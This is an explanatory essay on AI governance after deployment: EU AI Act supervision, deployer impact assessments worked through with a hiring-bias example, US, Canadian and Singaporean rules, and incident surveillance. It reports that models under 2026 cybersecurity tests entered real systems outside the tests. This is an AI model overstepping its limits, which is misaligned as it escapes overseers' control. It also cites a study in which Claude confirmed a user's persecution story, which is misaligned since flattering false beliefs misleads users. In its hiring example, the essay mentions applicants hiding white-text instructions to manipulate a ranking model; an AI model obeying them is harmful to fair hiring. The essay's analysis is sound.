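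The EU has given more specific powers to a central authority, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office already supervised general-purpose models, but its role in supervising products built on them was still in dispute at the end of April 2026. In July, the EU adopted a regulation amending Article 75 of the AI Act to give the office exclusive competence over AI systems developed by the same company as the underlying model, or by another company in the same group. The office has the same competence over AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

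The legislators kept exceptions for fields with their own supervision. These include regulated products such as medical devices, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The division looks like this in practice:

| Who is responsible for what | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Google, for its Gemini assistant | AI Office |
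| A start-up, for a recruitment tool built on Gemini | National authority |
| Google, for a medical device built on Gemini | National authority |
| A social network, for a chatbot built into its very large platform | AI Office |
| A school, for its own use of the Gemini assistant | National authority |

This arrangement deals with a weakness of the British one. When a fault in Gemini's own assistant affects users in 27 countries, one authority can examine both the model and the product. It can require access to the system, inspect the company's offices, question staff, impose fines, and have a system withdrawn from the market. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the authority can also recover its costs from companies that broke the rules.

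The AI Office will need enough staff to use these powers. The European Union called on the Commission to provide adequate resources, including permanent technical experts, but set no number. If a national authority suspects a violation, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. That is longer than the three months between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the model could be out of date before an investigation starts.

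The AI Office's exclusive competence also covers only duties under the AI Act. Those duties are light for a general assistant whose maker does not intend it for any high-risk use, so the office may have little to enforce when such an assistant gives bad health advice. The office supervises deployers only if they belong to the same company or group as the provider, so a hospital that lets its staff use ChatGPT still answers to its national authority for its own duties, even though the office supervises OpenAI.

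## Impact assessment by the deploying organisation

A hospital that lets its staff use ChatGPT knows things that neither OpenAI nor a regulator can easily find out, such as which wards use it and whether anyone checks the answers. This suggests a reply to the argument that general-purpose AI has too many uses to assess. Nearly every professional use exists because an organisation chose it. If each organisation assesses its own uses, the number of assessors grows with the number of contexts, and no single assessor has to examine 45,000 of them.

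The usual tool is an impact assessment. The organisation examines whom a system may harm, decides what it will do about that harm, and documents both, usually before the system is used.

### One employer's assessment

Suppose a private supermarket chain gets 1,200 applications a year for store manager jobs. It wants a general-purpose model to rank them so that its recruiters can interview the top quarter.

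The chain first describes how recruiters will actually use the model. "The model supports our recruiters" is too vague to assess. A useful description includes the fact that the model receives the CV and cover letter, the instructions and model version the chain uses, and the likelihood that recruiters will never open the 900 applications at the bottom of the list. The chain should also record how recruiters chose before, because their choices may have been biased too.

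Next the chain lists the people affected, including applicants in general, people with foreign qualifications, disabled applicants, parents returning to work and anyone whose CV has an unusual format. For each group, it writes down what could go wrong and whether anybody would notice. Mistakes in hiring usually go unnoticed, because a rejected applicant rarely learns the reason and the chain never finds out how well that person would have run a store. An applicant can also try to manipulate the model by hiding an instruction to it in white text on a white page.

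The chain won't find these errors in ordinary operation, so it has to test for them. It runs the model on last year's applications, from 700 men and 500 women, without using the results to hire anyone.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 700 | 500 |
| In the model's top 300 | 196 | 104 |
| Selection rate | 28% | 20.8% |

The ratio of the two rates is 0.208/0.28 ≈ 0.74. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies have used since the 1970s, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The difference is 7.2 percentage points, with a standard error of

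√(0.28 · 0.72/700 + 0.208 · 0.792/500) ≈ 0.025

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 12 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't show that the model is at fault, because the men may have had more experience.

To find the cause, the chain copies 100 applications and changes a single detail in each copy. Suppose that changing the first name makes no difference, but adding a two-year career break, which women take more often, moves an applicant down by 90 places on average. The chain decides that a break is a poor indicator of how well someone would run a store, tells the model to ignore it, and tries again on applications from another year, also from 700 men and 500 women. This time the model picks 182 men (26%) and 118 women (23.6%). The ratio has risen to 0.91, though the true gap could still be as large as 7 percentage points.

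Even a model that ranked applicants at random would produce equal selection rates, so the chain also has two experienced recruiters independently read 150 applications without seeing the model's ranks. The model isn't good enough for the job if it leaves out many more of the applicants both recruiters would interview than a third recruiter does.

Human oversight needs the same amount of detail. A recruiter who sees the score first may look for reasons to agree with it, so the chain could show the application first. Recruiters could also read 50 randomly chosen applications from the bottom 900. If 5% of those 900 deserved an interview, the sample would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. Applicants need to know that the chain uses AI and have a way to ask a person to read their application again before somebody else gets the job.

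Someone other than the manager who bought the system and promised savings from it should then decide whether to go ahead. They can refuse, or approve with conditions, such as stopping if the ratio falls below 0.8 in any half-year. The chain repeats the relevant parts of the assessment when the supplier updates the model, or when the chain edits the instructions or starts using the system for another job, because warehouse workers' CVs may contain different clues from those of store managers.

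### What EU law requires of the employer

The AI Act treats ranking job applicants as high-risk, so the chain would have duties under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* (the service desk is a European Commission website). A deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
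- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it seems to present a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them, and tell workers and their representatives before using it on staff

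These duties cover much of the oversight in the example, but none of them requires the chain to compare selection rates. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* also requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use, but only from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is exempt. A public hospital that ranks applicants with AI must therefore do the assessment, but a supermarket that does the same need not.

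In the assessment, the deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, how human oversight will work, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It then notifies the authority of the results. It may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the provider, but it must update the information when something changes.

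This assessment is close to the supermarket's procedure, but without the test. A hospital could write "the system may disadvantage women" under risks and "a recruiter reviews the ranking" under oversight without measuring either. The authority receives the result but doesn't have to approve it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* interprets the duty as a minimum standard, so national authorities may be able to demand more. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) argues that rights beyond the 23 named in the Act are also at stake.

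The supermarket is still subject to data-protection law, which has its own impact assessment. Britain's data-protection regulator says the use of AI will require one "in the vast majority of cases", according to *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023). The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets deployers copy relevant parts of a data-protection assessment into the fundamental-rights assessment.

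To compare selection rates by ethnicity or disability, an employer needs data that EU law normally forbids it to process. The amendment also allows deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Deployers must protect the data, not pass them on, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The new article explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

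### When the employer becomes the provider

An employer that buys a recruitment tool and uses it as instructed is a deployer, but one that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants may become a provider, with much heavier duties. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case explicitly includes general-purpose systems. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of a chatbot that a third party puts into service for a high-risk purpose.

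| Organisation and use | Role for this system | Fundamental-rights assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket ranks applicants with a purchased recruitment tool | Deployer | No |
| Public hospital does the same | Deployer | Yes |
| Supermarket sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants | Provider and deployer | No |
| Bank scores loan applicants with a purchased tool | Deployer | Yes |

As a provider, the supermarket would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which it would carry out itself for recruitment uses. It would have to document a model that it did not train. The original provider must help with this, and the amendment specifies that it must supply sufficient documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Breaches can now lead to fines.

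But the original provider has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception resembles the escape clause in the French draft of 2022, without the condition that the exclusion be in good faith. But it is less generous to developers in that they keep their duties concerning the model itself. Still, an employer that has ignored or not read the terms of use may get no help, even though it needs help most.

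Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a new *model*. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters once on 10,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁸, half a million times less. The supermarket could therefore fine-tune its ranking model without becoming a model provider, but it would still be the provider of the recruitment system.

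None of the high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the Annex III delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards. As of June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on high-risk classification, responsibilities along the value chain and substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

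Waiting for standards is reasonable, because thousands of employers would otherwise have had to guess what compliance required. But a high-risk system put on the market before the new date is covered by the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, unless an update to the underlying model counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

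### Colorado drops the requirement

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have gone further than the EU's for private employers. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care, and it required annual impact assessments. The law never took effect, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

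Colorado's new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as whom to hire. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual assessments but keeps requirements on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). A lawsuit by xAI could still delay it.

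Businesses also want more time. The attorney general's office published draft rules on 6 October and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement isn't binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. He has a point about the uncertainty, but the state had already replaced a duty to look for harm in advance with duties to notify people and keep records. A rejected applicant who receives a notice still doesn't know whether the model treats women worse than men.

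### How such duties have worked

New York City has required something like the supermarket's test since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates.

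*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool is out of scope, or is ignoring the law. An employer that expects a bad audit result also has a reason to interpret the law narrowly.

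The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. When New York's State Comptroller reviewed it in December 2025, the responsible department had received only two complaints about such tools, which is unsurprising because candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

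Since 2020, Canadian federal departments that automate administrative decisions have had to assess their systems with an online questionnaire and publish the result. The answers produce a score that puts the system in one of four impact levels, each with its own safeguards. For example, the system may decide alone at the second level, but a human must make the final decision at the third. This is a sensible way to match effort to risk, and it gives a small department somewhere to start.

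But the department answers the questions about its own project. Strong planned safeguards reduce the score by 15%, so a project that scores 58% can fall below the 50% boundary between the second and third levels. The department could then avoid having a human make the decision because it promised other precautions. Publication has also been patchy. In 2024 researchers at Western University in Ontario launched a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, when departments had published only around 20 assessments. Many of the tools didn't need an assessment because they made no administrative decisions, but the register suggests that the published assessments gave a very incomplete picture of how the government used AI.

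In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and media regulator tried to address the lack of skill with a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI, in fields such as banking and healthcare, with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers found that deciding what to test was much of the work, because the relevant risks depended on the application. Suitable test data seldom existed, so the teams had to create it. They learned more by examining intermediate steps, such as which documents a system retrieved, than by judging only the final answer. When they used AI to judge results, they needed people to check its judgments.

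The pilot is good evidence that outside specialists can help a willing deployer, but much weaker evidence about ordinary deployers, because the participants had volunteered. It also didn't measure whether their systems later caused less harm, and it covered only seventeen applications, far fewer than a law on high-risk AI would cover.

### The case against dividing the work

Dividing the assessments among deploying organisations still leaves a large amount of work in total. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service alone had more than 18,000 customer organisations by late 2023. If each had three high-stakes uses and spent 80 hours on each assessment, one round would take 4.3 million hours, or about 2,400 years of full-time work. Each organisation's share would take one person six weeks, which a bank can easily manage but a small care home may not. There may also be too few people who can do the assessments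 well. Brown warned in 2023 that small companies serving customers directly may lack the power, access or capability to address all the risks.

The deploying organisation also has an incentive to reach a mild verdict. By the time of the assessment, somebody has usually chosen the system and announced the savings. A finding of bias delays the project, and a rejected applicant might use it in court, whereas a vague assessment causes no trouble unless an authority reads it. The supermarket can reduce this problem by letting somebody else decide, though it still chooses that person.

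The AI Act doesn't apply to deployers who use AI for purely personal purposes (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It would be unreasonable to expect a parent to write an impact assessment before asking about a fever. But most ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work, so the exemption leaves most of that product's use unassessed.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines a related difficulty with developers who modify existing models, for instance by fine-tuning them, but doesn't cover deployers who use a model as it is. Developers who modify models are numerous and range from individuals to multinationals. Many can't see how the original developer built the model, so they may not notice when they damage its safeguards, which can happen even when they fine-tune on harmless data. Rules for all of them could drive small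 firms out of the market, and some would ignore the rules because they expect no enforcement. If thousands of firms had to write safety cases, experts would be scarce and regulators would have less time to check each case.

Their conclusion is more moderate than this list suggests. They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone, and want any rules for upstream developers to cover the risks from later modifications. They think some downstream companies may eventually need duties of their own. Under their proposal, a company that modifies a regulated model would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable if it knowingly makes a significant change to the safeguards, or has other reason to believe it may have created unacceptable risks. It might do so by showing that the modified model still meets the assumptions of the original developer's safety case.

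The number of deployers alone is a weak argument against giving them duties. EU law already requires every employer to assess the dangers in its workplace, even though inspectors visit only some workplaces. That works partly because inspectors can see hazards such as a missing guardrail. But an inspector in New York can't tell from the outside whether an employer uses AI to rank applicants, so inspections may not be useful until there is a register of high-stakes uses.

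There is also a less obvious reason not to put all the duties downstream. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer who brings a technology to safety level *β*₀ and a specialist who then raises it to *β*₁. Safer products earn more revenue *r*, of which the developer gets a share *δ*. In the simplest version, their profits are

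developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Suppose *r* = 2, both cost factors are 1, and the developer and the specialist share revenue equally (in the full model, they bargain over the shares). Without regulation, each adds 0.5 to the product's safety, which reaches 1. If a regulator requires the specialist to bring safety to at least 0.9, the developer can invest nothing, because the specialist has to reach 0.9 anyway. The developer's profit then rises from 0.75 to 0.9, the specialist's falls from 0.75 to 0.09, and safety drops from 1 to 0.9.

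| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the specialist | Developer's level | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The result applies to weak rules, since a stricter minimum for the specialist can still raise safety. The model is also very simplified, as it reduces safety to one number and assumes that customers pay for it. But it shows a real danger in asking deployers to do everything, because a developer may invest less in safety if someone else is responsible for the outcome.

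### Harm that no single assessment shows

Even honest and competent assessments can miss harm that is spread across many organisations. Like the accountancy firm in the British government's example, a small employer has too few applicants to tell bias from chance. If 40 such employers, each with 50 male and 50 female applicants, use a tool that selects 28% of men and 20.8% of women in the long run, about 35 will find no significant difference.

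Other harms would remain invisible even with perfect data from each employer. If ten employers choose independently and each shortlists a quarter of applicants, someone with average prospects who applies to all ten has about a 6% chance of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same model in the same way, and it ranks the same people lowest each time, as many as 75% of applicants could be rejected by every employer. Each employer still shortlists a quarter of its applicants, and its selection rates for men and women may be equal, so an assessor who looks at only one employer cannot tell that some applicants were rejected by all ten.

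Shared templates would reduce the cost of assessments. The AI Office has to develop a questionnaire for the fundamental-rights assessment, including an automated version. A good questionnaire would save a hospital from inventing its own list of risks and make assessments easier to compare. But Canada's experience suggests that organisations can fill in a form without investigating a system's effects. The template should therefore cover results as well as intentions. For a recruitment system, these would include how many applicants the deployer tested, the selection rates, and how often recruiters overruled the model.

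Pooled testing would help more. Many of the supermarket's tests, such as changing a name or adding a career break, would give much the same result at any employer using the same tool and instructions. A supplier or trade association could run them once, with an outside tester like those Singapore used, and leave each employer to check its own applicants and recruiters. Suppose 500 employers would otherwise spend $20,000 each, or $10 million in total. If the common tests cost $300,000 and the local checks $3,000 per employer, the total falls to $1.8 million. The employers could also send their selection rates to the tester, who would notice the difference that 35 of the 40 missed.

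The pool has to keep unlike cases apart. If one employer's settings favour men and another's favour women, the combined rates can look equal even though both employers have a problem. A mistake in a shared test affects every employer that relies on it, so regulators should repeat some of the tests themselves. To find applicants whom every employer rejects, the pool would need to follow the same people across employers, which would require the employers to share personal data that most of them have no right to exchange. The tool's supplier may already process all of those applications, but it can't use them to look for such applicants either, as long as each customer's data stay separate.

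## Surveillance after release

An organisation can assess only the uses it knows about, and can sample only from contexts that somebody has listed. One reply to the argument from too many uses is that nobody has to foresee the rest, because if an unexpected use proves dangerous, people will notice and report the harm, and the developer can then correct the model. Medicine already works partly like this. Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. Collecting and analysing evidence of harm after a product's release is called post-market surveillance.

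### From a report to a correction

Suppose people have 5 million conversations a month with a general assistant about how much of a medicine to take. Surveillance of this use has seven steps:

1. Define the event. "Bad medical advice" is too vague to count, but "someone needed treatment after taking a dose that the assistant suggested" is precise enough.
2. Collect reports from users, doctors and companies that build on the model, along with data on how people use it.
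3. Estimate how many uses lie behind the reports. Ten reports from 10,000 conversations are much more alarming than ten from 5 million.
4. Look for a signal, such as more reports than chance would explain.
5. Trace the problem to the model or to the setting, which includes the instructions, the tools and the people.
6. Correct it.
7. Check that the correction worked.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, focus on the first three steps. They point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use the systems, and how often a use causes harm. To separate these, an analyst first writes down who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period.

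Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns people in the US who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated the number of replies that encourage such thoughts or fail to discourage them. No source gives this number, so they combined several. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published figures on how often its models respond badly. Mengesha and colleagues extended these figures to all chatbots and multiplied them by estimates of the number of US users.

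| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |

The number of harmful replies rose by two thirds, while their share of conversations fell by almost half. Each conversation had therefore probably become safer, although someone who saw only the incidents would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous. The estimates are rough. When Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that allowed for errors in them, they found a 59% probability that use had grown while the rate of harm fell, and a 10% probability that the rate had risen. In the remaining runs, the trends were too close to flat to classify. The 4 million figure also counts harmful replies rather than injuries, so it can't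 be used to work out what share of injuries the database missed.

The fourth step requires a threshold. Suppose the developer normally gets two reports a month of people who fell ill after asking about a medicine, most of them coincidences. Six or more would arrive by chance in about one month in 60. Six is a reasonable threshold for one context, but a developer who applies it to 900 high-risk contexts will get about 15 false alarms a month. The content of the reports can help more than their number. Three reports from parents who describe the same confusion between two drugs are a stronger signal than six unrelated complaints.

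### How many people come to harm first

Suppose the assistant's advice about medicines harms someone in one of every 100,000 conversations, and 1% of these harms lead to a report. In a month with 5 million conversations, the assistant harms about 50 people, and the developer can expect 0.5 reports. If the cases are independent, the probability of at least one report is

1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39

or 39%. In most months, the developer therefore hears nothing. A single report may also look like a coincidence, so suppose the developer investigates after the third.

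| Share of harms reported | Expected reports a month | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three | Average number harmed by the third report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% | 1.4% | 300 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92% | 46% | 60 |
| 10% | 5 | 99% | 88% | 30 |

If a share *r* of harms leads to a report, there are on average 1/*r* harms for every report, however many people use the assistant. A more popular product gets its third report sooner, but on average just as many people have been harmed by then. The developer can reduce that number by making harms easier to report, for instance with a button in the app, or by asking poison centres to record whether a caller had consulted an AI.

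The developer could also search the conversations directly, which would reveal dangerous answers even when nobody acts on them. Suppose only one dangerous answer in ten hurts someone, because most users notice the mistake or ask a pharmacist. The month's log then contains 500 dangerous answers. An automated detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would flag 400 dangerous answers and about 5,000 harmless ones.

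At five minutes each, reading all of the flagged conversations would take 450 hours, or about three full-time reviewers. A random sample of 300 would be enough to discover that there is a problem, since it would include about 22 dangerous answers and take 25 hours to read. Direct log analysis could therefore reveal within days a problem that would take about six months to detect through reports at a rate of 1%. The reviewers would still have to read the rest if the developer wanted to warn everyone who got a dangerous answer.

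### Reading the developer's own traffic

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for analysing its traffic (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, writes a title and description for each group, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse without reading the conversations. On 19,476 artificial chats whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy.

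Clio is also cheap. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so all 5 million in the example would cost about $2,400. Analysts also don't need to know in advance what they are looking for. Clio once found a large group of requests, from many different accounts, for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the network. When Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, it used Clio to look for misuse that its earlier tests hadn't covered.

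Clio can also check other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety filters often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Rare harms are much harder for Clio to find. To protect privacy, its ordinary runs discard small groups of chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such a system might leak private information, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too small a group. Even the 500 dangerous answers in the earlier example could be discarded if they concerned dozens of different medicines. Anthropic's safety investigations don't use this minimum size, and a few authorised staff can link the results to accounts. But Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

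The published results also exclude business users. Anthropic runs safety investigations on part of its API traffic, but leaves out trusted organisations whose agreements forbid it to retain their data. A hospital has good reason to want such an agreement to protect its patients' privacy, but the developer then couldn't see a dangerous pattern in the hospital's conversations.

Searching for a specific behaviour can find cases that sorting conversations by general topic would hide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to screen 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for ways in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, found in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, was of distorted beliefs, for example when Claude emphatically confirmed a user's story of persecution. At that rate, a service with 5 million conversations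 a month could have several thousand such cases each month.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes a detector for psychological risks that examines only the AI's replies, which limits how much it intrudes on users. It warns that a detection is not evidence that a particular user came to harm, and that the detector's estimated probabilities may not hold for real traffic. The developer would therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate, 0.1% in the example, on real conversations, and someone would have to read a few of them to do so.

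Log analysis also leaves the developer in control of the evidence. Anthropic published unflattering findings about its own product, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data. An outside auditor with access to a sample of the logs could check whether a company's account of them is accurate.

### What companies have to report

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. According to DLA Piper (2025), these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission has tried to clarify them in draft guidance with practical examples.

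| Incident | Latest time to report after learning of it |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before making any change to the system that could obscure the cause, and they have seven days to take appropriate measures. These rules are sensible for incidents that somebody has noticed, but the deadlines start only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident, so they do not help with the 99% of harms in the example that go unreported.

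The duty also applies to little so far. The reporting rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, but the first of the postponed high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them after release. The European Union gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, which leaves providers three months to use them before the first deadline.

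A general assistant that tells a parent the wrong dose will usually fall outside Article 73, because its maker doesn't intend it for a high-risk use. If the underlying model poses systemic risk, Article 55 requires the model's developer to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should encourage developers to report incidents they might otherwise keep quiet about for fear of liability.

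Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice adds a duty to monitor such models after release. But as Mengesha and colleagues note, neither the Code nor Article 72 specifies how to analyse the data, so two companies could both comply and still produce figures that can't be compared.

California's SB 53 is narrower than the EU rules. It covers a handful of developers of the most advanced models, who must report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. A wrong dose that injures one child fits none of these categories. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from 2027. Neither state requires the reports to be public, and the EU has no mandate to combine its two sets of reports or to publish them. A hospital may therefore never learn that another had the same problem.

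### What reports leave out

Public incident databases collect reports of incidents that legal reporting requirements don't cover, mostly from news articles. They over-represent dramatic events that the English-language press covers, and they often include several articles about the same event. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries about chatbots and self-harm in the OECD's database for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, three incidents remained. In the AI Incident Database, 12 entries for the same year represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all from two entries that summarised a widespread problem.

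Social media posts reach further into everyday use. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorted such posts by the harms they described and found 74,000 about privacy alone, including posts about trade secrets leaked through AI tools and complaints about monitoring at work. Such posts can suggest categories of harm missing from official forms, but they are weak evidence of how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and didn't post about it.

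Medical devices should be an easier case, because each has a maker and an intended purpose. In the US, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals have long had to report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found only 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of those reports.

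Many reports lacked basic information, more often than reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(Some of the paper's figures disagree with each other. The counts behind the 73% work out at 65%. The text also attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but in the accompanying table the four largest product categories make up 82%.)

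The reports were also hard to interpret. The two classified as deaths both involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither death had any apparent connection to the device. Two other reports described a remote patient monitoring system whose emergency alerts never reached the intended recipients, which could kill someone if it happened again. Because the database doesn't record how often people use each device, nobody can tell whether the microbe system is unusually unreliable or its maker is just more conscientious than most about reporting problems.

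Babic and colleagues describe an error that individual reports cannot reveal. A device estimates an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 of them have it. No single patient can report a mistake, because someone with an 80% chance of having a disease may still be healthy. The error can be found only by comparing the predictions with the outcomes across all the patients.

In a second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked whether reports had preceded recalls. They searched the same US database and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 21 of the 77 devices with a report or notice (27%) and 22 of the 826 without one (2.7%). A report is a useful warning, though some of the notices may have been part of the recall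 itself. But more than half of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either source, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe.

The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, long enough for a developer to replace a general-purpose model several times.

### Finding the cause and fixing it

Suppose a developer has received three reports, each describing a child who was given an adult dose of the same medicine. The developer first repeats the conversations many times with the same model version, instructions and tools, and then changes one of these at a time. If the model also makes the mistake without instructions or tools, the fault is at least partly in the model. If the mistake occurs only with one pharmacy's instructions, the pharmacy can fix it. If the answer was correct but the parents confused millilitres with teaspoons, showing the dose differently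 may solve the problem.

Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device were particularly likely to precede a recall. Research has paid less attention to these problems. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of the ethical qualities of AI systems. Of these, 57% assessed the model, 43% its output, and 25% the interaction between users and output (some measures counted more than once). Few came with guidance on what result should prompt a change to the system.

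An incident can result from both a model's behavior and the way it was set up. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had entered real systems outside the tests. A mistaken setup and the models' own conduct had both contributed.

Whoever notices a problem needs a way to tell the company that can fix it. Brown made this point about deployers in 2023, and it applies especially to a small pharmacy that rents its chatbot from a vendor, which rents the model from a developer. If the pharmacy's complaint stops at the vendor, the developer never learns that 40 other pharmacies had the same problem.

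Once the developer knows the cause, it can correct the model for every user if it runs the model on its own computers. It can add a filter or an instruction within hours and retrain the model later, whereas a car maker that finds faulty brakes has to get every owner to a garage. This is the best argument for surveillance as a response to the large number of contexts, because a report from one pharmacy can lead to a correction that protects every pharmacy, school and household using the service.

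A correction made for one use can also cause harm in others. If the developer makes the model refuse all questions about children's doses, a nurse loses a useful tool. The developer should first test the change on saved cases from other contexts, then release it to a small share of users.

A developer can't easily confirm from reports alone that a correction worked. With 0.5 expected reports a month, there is a 22% chance of receiving no reports for three months even if the correction did nothing. The developer would have to wait six months without a report to bring that chance down to 5%, by which time it may have replaced the model. With the detector from the earlier example, reviewers would have confirmed about 13 dangerous answers a day before the correction, so a single day without any would be strong evidence of improvement.

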